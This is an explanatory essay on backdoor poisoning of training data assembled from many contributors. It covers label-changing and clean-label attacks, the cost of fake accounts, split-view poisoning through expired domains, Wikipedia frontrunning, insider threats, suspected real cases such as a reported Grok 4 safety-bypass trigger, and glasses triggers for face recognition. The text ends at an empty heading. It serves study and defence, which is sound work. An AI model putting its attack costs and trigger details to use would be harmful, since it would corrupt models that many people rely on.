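# Backdoor poisoning when training data come from many uncontrolled sources

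## Backdoors, and how a dataset with many contributors is assembled

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model by slipping a few altered items into its training data. The trained model behaves normally on almost all inputs, but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular mark, such as a sticker on a road sign or a pair of glasses on a face. Computer scientists have studied these attacks since 2017, mostly on image classifiers, and much of the early work assumed that the attacker had access to the whole training set.

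Many real training sets are assembled from contributions by people, websites or organisations that have no dealings with one another, and none of them holds the whole dataset. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) present an attack for this setting in *NARCISSUS*. They give the example of a face recognition dataset that combines photographs from different users, and write of such cases, "It remains a question whether backdoor attacks still present a real threat." The answer depends on how the data are combined and on what someone who controls only a small part of them can do.

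### A patch and a false label

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. To set them, a developer collects pictures x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, … and runs an algorithm that looks for weights that make the sum

Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. Here f(xᵢ) is the model's output for picture i, and L, the loss, measures how far that output lies from the label. Nothing in the sum depends on who supplied a picture or on whether its label is true. Afterwards the developer tries the model on pictures held back from training, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough.

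Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that this procedure is easy to abuse. They copied some of the training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and brightened a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy. They gave the copies a wrong label and added them to the training set. For instance, a 1 with a bright corner might be labeled 5. Then they trained an ordinary network on the mixture. An altered 1 looks different from the correctly labeled 1s only in its corner, so the algorithm can fit both only by finding weights that respond to the corner.

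The network that Gu and colleagues trained on untouched data read 99.5% of digits correctly. They tried the single-pixel attack on all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label, and the error on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the bright pixel, the tampered networks returned the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The developer's own test does not reveal the backdoor, because its held-back pictures have no bright pixel in the corner.

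The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. When the mark was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, the network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. Using a picture of a bomb instead of the square raised the share of marked stop signs classified as speed limit signs to 94.2%, but lowered accuracy on unmarked signs further, to 87.1%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

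In the standard terminology, the hidden behaviour is the backdoor, and the bright pixel or yellow square is the trigger. A poisoned sample is a training item that the attacker has altered or mislabelled to plant the backdoor. The target class is the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. In face recognition, this is a person's identity, though many such systems use face embedding models, which compare faces as vectors instead of choosing from a fixed list of people.

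The attack results in *BadNets* are weaker evidence about datasets with many contributors than they appear. The attacker is a company hired by a customer to train the model, so it holds the entire dataset and may change the training settings. Gu and colleagues did change them in some runs to make the training converge. They also checked that the bottom right corner was dark in every unmodified image, so that no clean image would set off the backdoor by accident. A contributor who sees only their own images cannot check this. Gu and colleagues reported success when poisoned images made up 10% of the digit training set, far more than one person among thousands could normally supply.

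### Measuring an attack

Backdoor attacks are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. For the yellow square it was 90.3%. Rates from different attacks are not always directly comparable, because the traffic sign attack only had to get stop signs misclassified, whereas other attacks aim to do this for inputs from every class, which is harder. Even a clean model can assign some triggered inputs to the target class by mistake. When Zeng and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it did so for 0.44% of triggered images.

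The poison count is the number of poisoned samples, and the poison ratio is that number divided by the size of the training set. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, 25 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 gave a ratio of 0.05%. In a set of 100,000 images, they needed 50 poisoned images for the same ratio. The percentage also depends on the denominator, since the 25 CIFAR-10 images were 0.5% of the target class.

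Attacks also differ in how the poisoned samples are labeled. In a label-changing, or "dirty-label", attack such as *BadNets*, the labels are wrong. A person who inspects the data can see the error when a picture of a stop sign is labeled "speed limit". To address this weakness, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) sought poisoned samples that would pass inspection in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. An attack is called clean-label if its poisoned samples carry labels that look correct to a human inspector.

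Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out. If an attacker puts a trigger on correctly labelled pictures of birds, the pictures already contain everything the algorithm needs to predict "bird", so it relies little on the trigger. Zeng and colleagues found that this naive version works on CIFAR-10 only if the attacker poisons around 70% of the target class. Turner and colleagues got round this by making the pictures hard to classify, so that the trigger was the easier cue.

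The American standards agency NIST (2025) instead distinguishes the two families by whether the attacker controls the labels. The two definitions usually classify an attack the same way, but they differ when an attacker writes his own captions and chooses correct ones to pass review. Because he controls the labels, this attack is not clean-label under NIST's definition, but it is under Turner and colleagues'.

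Some related attacks, such as what NIST calls availability poisoning, fall outside the question. In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model bad at everything, for example by getting a spam filter trained on "spam" full of words from legitimate mail until the filter is useless. Developers can usually catch this by watching ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted backdoor leaves those figures almost unchanged and produces one chosen error when the trigger appears. The journal version of *BadNets*, the 2017 work by Gu, Liu and colleagues, also describes an untargeted backdoor, where the trigger can cause any wrong answer. For either kind of backdoor, the attacker must influence the training data and later present the trigger to the finished model, which in face recognition may only require putting on the glasses.

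### Who supplies, who labels, who keeps the records

A contributor is any person, account, website or organisation that supplies part of the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes outsiders who send samples directly to a collector from those who leave altered data on the web for a collector's program to pick up. It treats joint training across many devices as another case. For face images, the corresponding arrangements are uploads by users, scraping, and pooling by organisations, and they give an attacker different powers.

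When a service collects photographs through uploads, users supply pictures of themselves, and the service normally labels each picture with the name on the account. Contributors therefore in effect label their own data, and a user who uploads someone else's photograph under his own name supplies a false label. The service is well placed to keep source records, stored information that ties each training item to its contributor and time of collection, because it already has the account and time of each upload.

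Uploads also concentrate each contributor's influence in one class. PubFig, a face dataset that Zeng and colleagues used, has 12,454 training images of 83 people, or about 150 each. If those people had uploaded their own pictures, a typical person would control just over 1% of the dataset but every image in one class.

In scraping, a collector's program fetches images that people have posted for their own purposes, usually without knowing that they are contributing to a dataset. Labels may come from a caption, a search term, a hired annotator or another model, so an attacker may have considerable control over them or none. The source record is at best a web address and a download time, and an address identifies a site more often than a person. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, describe a common mixture, in which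 a developer has a small private set and adds data from several online sources. An attacker can access some of the online data but none of the private data. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) adds third-party uploads and crowdsourced annotation to the sources that developers combine, so an image and its label may come from different strangers.

When organisations pool their datasets, each contributes images it has already labelled by its own rules. Any detailed source records stay with that organisation, and the combined set may show only which organisation supplied an image. That reveals little about the image's origin if the organisation collected it from outsiders. *ProtegoFed* (2026) models this situation for language data. In its model, every organisation in the group is honest, but an upstream data provider is the attacker, and members unknowingly collect poisoned data. Poisoned data may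 dominate at some members even though most of the group's data are clean.

Federated learning is a variant in which members train one model together by exchanging updates to its weights, without sharing their data. The coordinator therefore cannot check what data produced an update. The group may also be small, and *BadFU* (2025) points out that among a handful of organisations with very different data, one malicious member could plausibly hold most of the data for a particular class.

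### Why many contributors might protect a model

The argument that a many-contributor dataset resists backdoors usually arrives as a single thought, but it contains three separate claims:

1. The attacker cannot see the other contributors' data.
2. The attacker cannot alter the other contributors' data.
3. The attacker controls too small a share of the data to matter.

Each of them can be true of a dataset without protecting it, because the attacker may not need the thing he lacks.

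That a contributor cannot see the rest of the dataset is a fair objection to much of the earlier literature. Zeng and colleagues observe that earlier clean-label attacks relied on knowledge of training data from all classes, and that a single data provider often does not know which classes the developer will use. A person who submits his own face, for example, does not know who else will be in the system. Li and colleagues found that existing attacks succeed less often when the attacker can draw on only part of the data. But an attacker who crudely changes labels may not need to see much of the data, since the bright pixel in *BadNets* was an arbitrary choice.

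The claim that the attacker cannot alter other people's data is probably the most accurate of these claims, unless somebody takes over another person's account or website. But it may also be the least useful as a defence, because an attacker who can add data has no obvious need to alter what is already there. In the digit experiments, the poison consisted of extra images, and the honest ones were left unchanged.

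Most people who speak of dilution seem to mean the claim about share. Goldblum and colleagues describe attackers in federated learning as weak in that they have access to only a small part of the data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) assumes that attackers typically control only a small fraction and examines how small a fraction is enough.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) makes an argument similar to the dilution argument. A model's owner hands out training steps one at a time to a community of outside trainers, and honest steps gradually undo the effect of malicious ones. The proof that the attacker's chances fall towards zero also assumes that the owner picks trainers at random, verifies some of the steps (10% in the experiments) and keeps the end date of training secret. The parallel with data is loose, because training usually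 goes over the same dataset many times (200 in the CIFAR-10 runs of Zeng and colleagues), and a poisoned sample reappears on every pass, including the last one.

The opposing argument is that every added contributor is another way in for an attacker. Conventional security keeps outsiders away from a system, whereas dataset creators, as Goldblum and colleagues put it, often "invite the outside world in". If each contributor is malicious with probability q, independently of the others, a dataset with n contributors has at least one attacker with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 10,000, a figure chosen for illustration, that probability is about 10% with 1,000 contributors and about 63% with 10,000. Over the same range, each contributor's share of the data falls from 0.1% to 0.01% if all contribute equally.

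The calculation favors the defender in one respect, because it counts each contributor as a separate person. A single attacker may run many fake contributor accounts (a Sybil attack), so a long list of names is weak evidence that control is widely spread.

So the claim about small shares and the claim about extra ways in can both be true of the same dataset. Which one matters more depends on whether a backdoor needs a certain proportion of poisoned samples or only a certain number. If every user uploads 50 photographs, an attacker with one account can contribute at most 50 poisoned samples whether the service has a thousand users or a million, but those samples make up a smaller share of the larger dataset.

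## How poisoned items reach a collection that nobody fully controls

An attacker who wants 50 poisoned images in a dataset first has to get somebody to collect them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that a large literature assumes the attacker can alter the training data and studies the damage he could do. They examined whether he could get poisoned data in at all. What he controls also depends on how he gets it in. A user who uploads a photograph often supplies its label as well, whereas someone who takes over an old web address can swap the picture but cannot change the caption.

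### Uploads, and the price of a second account

When a service collects pictures from its users, the attacker needs only an account. One account is often free, so the main obstacle is the number of pictures that the service will take from it. Suppose he needs m poisoned samples and each account can supply at most k. Then he needs m/k accounts, rounded up, and at a price of c per account he pays about

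(m/k) × c.

A cap on uploads lowers k, while identity checks and sign-up fees raise c. A daily cap, unlike a cap per account, only delays the attacker.

There is a market price for c, at least on large commercial platforms. Most of them text a code to new users to check that they have a phone number, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell the use of a number that can receive it. Researchers at Cambridge track these prices on more than 500 platforms. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports average prices over the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. An attacker who needs 50 poisoned samples and may upload five per account needs ten accounts, which cost about $1 at the British price or $49 at the Japanese price. If the service accepts only one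 sample per account, the total is about $5 or $247.

These sums are probably too low. A working account needs more than a phone verification. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 21%, each successful verification costs nearly five times the listed price if the seller keeps the fee for failures. A platform may also ban the internet address that failed registrations came from. The prices are for social networks and shops, and a company that collects faces for a recognition system could ask for more than a phone number.

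Identity checks seem to raise the price most. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. But people can sell accounts after passing such a check, so it does not permanently tie each account to a separate person. The security firm DomainTools reports in *SecuritySnack* that it found a Chinese-language wholesaler offering TikTok accounts that had supposedly cleared China's real-name registration. The advertisement is weak evidence that the accounts work, but it does suggest that there are buyers.

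A sign-up fee adds directly to c, but it also deters honest users, since few people will pay to give away their photographs. If the collector pays contributors instead, the attacker earns back part of his costs with every accepted picture. Cheap accounts also weaken any defence that counts how many contributors agree or looks for outliers.

### Text and pictures left for a crawler

When the collector scrapes the web, an attacker doesn't need an account with the collector to contribute data. He can publish his own page for the price of a domain name and hosting, and he controls both the picture and the surrounding text, from which the collector may take a caption. However, he can't be sure that a crawler will visit the page or that the collector's filters will keep its contents.

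*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much poisoned text would reach the training data if an attacker who owns no websites used automated tools to post comments on other people's pages. The estimate multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts outside content, that the crawler's text extraction preserves that content, and that the filters keep the page. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive where developers get much of the text for language models.

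Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Graf and colleagues replaced those comments with poisoned text in stored copies of the pages, so they posted nothing on live sites. The poisoned text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the rule-based, language and quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives an estimate that 0.13% of all pages would carry poisoned comments through extraction and filtering. The researchers also tried online advertisements, which would let an attacker pay to place text on other people's sites, but this failed because the main content of an advertisement does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

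An attacker who wants n documents in the final dataset has to try about n/0.0013 pages. For 250 documents, the number that Souly and colleagues (2025) found sufficient for a backdoor in a language model, that is roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who tries only pages with comments needs about 6,300 posts. That number may be too low, because Graf and colleagues counted every page on which they detected comments, and some comment systems may require a login.

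They also point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of a typical training set, which is 0.067%. But an attacker would have to comment on every page in the archive that takes comments to reach 0.13%, so the figure is better read as the chance of success per page tried. It also doesn't carry over to photographs, because image datasets go through different filters.

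### Buying an address that is already on the list

Some image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, without the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copying them raises privacy and copyright questions, so the maintainers publish only the list and each user downloads the images from the original sites. A user can download an image months or years after the maintainers looked at its address.

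Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this gap split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address. The attacker has to control what the address returns at the time of the download. He could break into the website, but he can also get that control legally, because anyone can take over a domain name once its holder stops paying to renew it. The new owner decides what every address on that domain returns, including the addresses that the dataset still lists.

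To measure how many domains had expired and could be bought, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains of ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They called a domain expired if all four lookups failed, and buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. Three of the datasets, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, contain pictures of faces, each labelled with the person's name.

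| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |

Older datasets tend to be more vulnerable, but even a new one can be vulnerable on the day it is released. COYO-700M came out while the researchers were writing their paper, and they checked it the same day. Expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed before its release.

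The best-known estimate from this work is that, at July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. The face datasets are far smaller, and 0.01% of PubFig is about six images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled around 190 images in PubFig and 600 in FaceScrub.

The new owner of a domain could not have chosen the names attached to its images, since the published list fixes the labels. But he can still make a label false by changing the image. For example, if an address is listed under an actor's name, he can make it return a photograph of somebody else. He can also search the list for domains that host pictures of the person he wants.

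Carlini and colleagues tested such swaps by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M. In one experiment, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained a word such as "apple" with a single unrelated image, then trained a model on the result. They did this for ten words, and the model gave the unrelated image the intended label in 60% of cases. A similar attack made a safety filter classify harmless images as unsafe in about 90% of cases. These attacks were not backdoors, because each targeted one fixed image and used no trigger, but the same swaps could deliver backdoor samples.

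Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, and few people might still have been downloading old datasets. So the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures that they controlled, and when those pictures made up at least half of the address's requests to the researchers' domains. Even by this strict count, people downloaded CC-3M at least 29 times a month and FaceScrub at least seven times a month. More than 800 downloads went through the researchers' domains, and their server answered each request with "not found".

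### An edit just before the snapshot

Split-view poisoning requires lasting control of a web address. On a site that anyone can edit, an attacker controls a page for only a few minutes, until a moderator undoes the change. That is enough if a collector copies the page in those minutes, and Carlini and colleagues noticed that on Wikipedia an attacker can time the edit to coincide with the copying.

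Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live pages and instead offers complete copies, which developers use to train language models. It copies the English articles twice a month, on published dates and in a fixed order. An outsider can therefore predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour. In frontrunning, the attacker makes a harmful edit shortly before that time. A moderator may revert the edit an hour later, but the copy keeps the harmful version permanently.

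The attack costs no money. Its success depends on how quickly moderators revert the edits, and in 18 months of edit history about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From the timing errors and the reversion times, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get harmful edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 they examined looked easier to poison than English. They made no edits themselves. They doubt that an attacker would reach these figures, because Wikipedia limits how fast a user can edit and bans addresses that misbehave, but a backdoor would need far less than 6.5% of an encyclopedia.

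Wikipedia could reduce the risk of poisoning by copying articles in random order, or by holding each copy for a while and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Based on the figures for English Wikipedia, extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reversions that arrive in time from 50% to 90%. An attacker with many fake accounts could make either measure less effective by repeatedly restoring the malicious edit.

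### What a hash can check

A well-understood remedy for split-view poisoning uses a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single pixel changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. When the maintainer adds a picture x to the list, he stores its hash H(x). A user who later downloads x′ from the same address computes H(x′) and discards the picture if the hashes differ. The new owner of an expired domain can pass this check only by serving the original picture.

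The hash check shows only that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash. If a picture was already poisoned when the maintainer indexed it, every later download will match the stored hash. Hashes therefore don't protect against false uploads or pages built for crawlers, or against frontrunning, where the harmful edit is part of the official copy. A maintainer who adds hashes to an old list by downloading everything again will certify whatever the addresses return that day, including an attacker's pictures.

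Hash checks also reject pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed, which happens often. CC-3M had 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who kept only exact matches would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Some hash functions tolerate small changes, but Carlini and colleagues advise against them because an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes.

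FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study, but hardly anybody checked them, and only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset did. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes. Hashes are optional in LAION-400M, for the reason that CC-3M illustrates. Users of the six datasets can now check their downloads, but it is unclear how many do.

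Reviewers of the paper by Carlini and colleagues objected that the attack reveals no new weakness, because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers agreed that it works only there, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks that protection. Their reply seems the stronger point for someone deciding whether to trust a dataset.

### Someone on the collection team

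Carlini and colleagues assume throughout that the people who maintain, copy and distribute a dataset are honest. If one of them is malicious, or an attacker steals one of their passwords, most of the obstacles described so far disappear. Anyone with a maintainer's access can change labels, add or remove addresses on the list, and then compute the hashes from the altered version so that every check succeeds.

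This kind of access has no market price, unlike fake accounts. The attacker has to get hired, bribe an employee or break into a system. In a large project, the easiest target may be a temporary annotator with access to only a small part of the data. An attacker could also reach users of many datasets at once by slipping a change into the program that most people use to download image datasets.

A dishonest maintainer could also give most users a clean list and one chosen user a poisoned one. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, modelled on the logs that record website certificates. Users could then confirm that they have all received the same list, which would expose a secret substitution. If the maintainer poisoned the list for everybody, the copies would still match, and someone would have to notice the bad entries.

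### Whether anyone has done it

All the attacks so far are demonstrations or estimates. In the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini said that despite some 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning, "there are almost no 'real' attacks". He attributed this to researchers often studying the potential impact of an attack rather than whether it is possible.

He and his colleagues did look for one. A bought domain should have a new owner and pictures that differ from the originals. In CC-3M, where they had the original pictures, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one with both signs, which belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no case in LAION-400M, but that search was weaker. By August 2022, 183 million of its pictures had changed and 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at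 least one, so the team inspected only a sample of a few thousand domains.

Since then people have openly tried to poison training data. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that gives website owners hidden links to faulty computer code, so that crawlers will collect the code and models will learn from it. The project aims to make models worse in general rather than to plant a backdoor. An anonymous source said its members work for major American AI companies, but its method requires no inside access. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in Chinese models. The entry is a machine-written summary of a news article and identifies no affected model. Neither report demonstrates an effect on a trained model.

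Other reported cases of training-data poisoning probably involve search instead. Many chatbots look up web pages while they compose an answer, so a false page can change the answer without any training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a web page declaring himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Developers do not collect data, train a model and release it in a day, so despite Schneier's title the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning. The article's example of a success is a false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which appeared in an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo.

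The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources in many languages. In *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), Axios reported findings by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and an earlier warning from the American Sunlight Project that the network seemed to target chatbots more than people. There is little doubt about the network's scale. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual language model, cites a figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024 and an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The model's developers removed the network's sites from their training data. The audit figure alone does not distinguish claims a model learned in training from claims a chatbot had just looked up.

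Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that the network had manipulated chatbots. They argue that chatbots may have cited such sites because of "data voids", topics on which credible sources have published very little. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes that hostile states may deliberately target such gaps, so a data void and an attempt at manipulation can occur together. The sceptical study's evidence about training is also thin. Alyukov and colleagues call their analysis small-scale, and their methodological appendix notes that every chatbot they audited could search the web.

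The closest reported case to a backdoor in a commercial model involves Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The security company Lakera says that typing an exclamation mark followed by one person's Twitter handle switched off the model's safety rules. Lakera thinks the likely cause was training data containing many posts from X in which people used the handle in prompts meant to get around such rules. If so, many people together planted a working trigger through ordinary public posts, perhaps without intending to. However, Lakera sells protection against such attacks, and its explanation would need to be confirmed by xAI or by an examination of the training data.

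The clearest confirmed effects therefore come from laboratory experiments. Graf and colleagues, for instance, trained small language models on text with planted comments and measured a shift towards the attacker's preferred brand. Further training on clean examples reduced the shift but did not remove it. The experiment shows what such comments can do once they are in the data, but it did not test whether an outsider could get them there.

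### What a lack of cases can show

Surveys of practitioners do not fill the gap, because they measure concern about poisoning rather than count incidents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises several. Practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, whereas most research concerns inputs that fool a finished model. In one set of interviews, almost two thirds rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks, including poisoning. People who have never heard of poisoning are unlikely to report it.

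How much the silence means depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed an attack. Let p be the probability, before looking, that an attack has taken place, and d the probability that a search would find it if it had. If the search finds nothing, the probability of an attack falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30%. If a search finds nothing, p falls to about 4% when the search would find nine attacks out of ten, but only to about 28% when it would find one in ten.

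The chance of detecting an attack, d, was probably high for purchased domains in CC-3M because the researchers could compare the images with the originals, so finding no attacks there is real evidence that none occurred. In LAION-400M, d was lower. For uploads to a private company, the public's chance of learning about an attack may be close to zero, since outsiders cannot see the data and the company has little reason to announce a problem. Backdoors lower d further in all three cases, because a backdoor causes no incident to investigate until someone triggers it.

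Attacks may also be rare because attackers have better options. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cautions that most attacks in the research literature rest on mathematical computations that real attackers may not use. The routes into a dataset require much less expertise than that, but they require patience. The attacker has to wait for a collector to take his samples and for a developer to train on them, and he may never learn whether either happened, whereas the man with the hot-dog page had his result the next day.

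## What the attacker needs to know about other people's data

An attacker who gets pictures into a dataset cannot see the rest of it, and he usually does not know what kind of network the developer will train. How much this hinders him depends largely on whether he can choose the labels for his pictures.

### Attackers who choose the label

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed that the attacker knows neither the model nor any of the training data except what he adds. Their example is an office where face recognition has replaced badges. An insider slips a few pictures into the training set under the name of an employee who may enter most rooms. Later he shows the trigger to the camera, and the system identifies him as that employee.

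The researchers used a public collection of YouTube video frames, each labelled with the name of the person in it. They dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and around 600,000 images. They divided the images into separate sets for training the model, making poisoned samples and testing, so the attacker never worked with a picture that the developer trained on. A face classifier called DeepID, trained on the clean data, correctly named the person in 97.83% of ordinary test pictures. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target's name with a probability above 85%.

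In the simplest version, the trigger is a single photograph. The researchers took a picture of one man, Kevin Satterfield, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled them "Louisa Baileche". In all ten runs of the experiment, the trained model identified the original picture and 20 new noisy copies as Baileche. The five samples were less than 0.001% of the data, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

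In this test, the noise changed each colour value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the model only had to recognise a picture almost identical to five that it had trained on. The result is little evidence that the model would recognise the same man in a new photograph taken a week later, with different light and a different expression.

A pattern is more useful as a trigger because anybody can wear it. Chen and colleagues pasted a pair of glasses onto pictures of many different people and labeled every picture with the target's name. With 57 such samples, about 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time with medium-sized glasses, and other glasses did not set off the backdoor.

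The number of samples needed depended heavily on the glasses. When Chen and colleagues made the pattern faint in the training pictures, so that an inspector would hardly notice it, 57 samples still gave more than 90% success for medium or large purple sunglasses. Large glasses with thin black frames reached only 7.25% with the same number, and medium ones 22.13% with 115. All the pairs tested exceeded 90% only at 577 samples. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. Their headline figure of around 50 samples therefore holds for a conspicuous trigger, but a discreet one can require about ten times as many.

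They also attacked VGG-Face, a network that comes with 37 layers already trained on clean faces, so the developer retrains only the last layer on the poisoned data. This pretraining made some triggers harder to plant and at least one easier. The single-photograph attack still needed five samples. With medium purple sunglasses as the trigger, 115 samples now gave a success rate of 86.30% and 230 gave 93.13%. A random pattern spread over the whole picture needed only 11 samples to reach 99.86%.

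The researchers then tried real glasses. They photographed five friends in a pair of reading glasses and a pair of sunglasses, from five angles in each, which made 50 photographs. To test one person with one pair, they held back that person's five photographs and added the other four people's 20 to the training data under the target's name, along with up to 180 digitally edited pictures.

With the sunglasses, two of the five friends passed as the target in all five photographs after 40 poisoned samples. The other three never reached 100%, even after 200. The reading glasses were less effective, but after 80 samples at least one angle worked for every person. Each person had only five test photographs per pair of glasses, so one photograph changes their success rate by 20 percentage points. The trial is good evidence that ordinary glasses can work as a trigger on the face of someone the model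 has never seen, but it is too small to estimate reliably how often they would.

The attackers in these experiments also knew slightly more than the assumptions suggest. Their edited pictures came from the same video collection as the developer's, so the two sets probably showed many of the same people in similar quality. Apart from that, the attackers needed to know only that the target was in the system, which an office worker could guess from the staff list. A label-changing attacker supplies both the trigger and the name that goes with it, so the training algorithm can connect the two whatever the other contributors send.

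Some recent work on label-changing attacks still gives the attacker far more access. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), he can read and alter the whole released training set. The attack uses this access to choose which pictures to poison, so that fewer are needed. An attacker who can change labels benefits from seeing other people's data but does not need to see it. His ignorance of the data protects a model mainly when he cannot choose labels, for instance because hired annotators assign them or a reviewer discards every picture that does not match its label.

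### Why earlier clean-label attacks needed every class

In a clean-label attack, the attacker has to keep the labels correct, and so can poison only pictures that really belong to the target class. The natural features of those pictures compete with the trigger. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) reports a general belief that this makes clean-label attacks more difficult. Three earlier attacks get around the problem, but Zeng and colleagues point out that each needs data from all the classes.

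The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues makes the poisoned picture hard to recognise, and both ways of doing this require pictures from other classes. If the picture shows a bird, the attacker can change the pixels slightly in the direction that most confuses a classifier. To find that direction, he needs a classifier trained on birds and the other classes. He can also use an image generator to mix features of a bird with features of, say, a frog, but he has to train the generator on pictures of both.

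The Hidden Trigger attack (Saha et al., 2020) keeps the trigger out of the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a dog and runs the picture through a network, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. He then alters a picture of a bird, too slightly for a human to notice, until its features are close to those of the dog picture. The altered picture still looks like a bird and has the correct label. A model that learns to label it a bird will tend to label dogs with the trigger as birds too. The attacker needs pictures of dogs and, for the best results, a network trained on clean pictures from every class.

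Sleeper Agent, by Souri and colleagues, imitates the effect of a label-changing attack. Each training sample pushes the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient. The attacker alters pictures of birds until they push the weights in the same direction as marked pictures of dogs falsely labeled "bird" would. To calculate these gradients, the attacker needs the victim's model or several stand-ins trained on all the classes.

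A surrogate model is one that the attacker trains or downloads because he cannot access the victim's model. In these attacks, the surrogate's quality is limited by the attacker's access to other people's data. To attack a face recognition service, he would have to collect photographs of the other users, and he may not know who they are. Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent are further limited because a backdoor built for marked dogs works only for dogs, not for other classes such as horses or trucks.

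### A trigger that strengthens the target class

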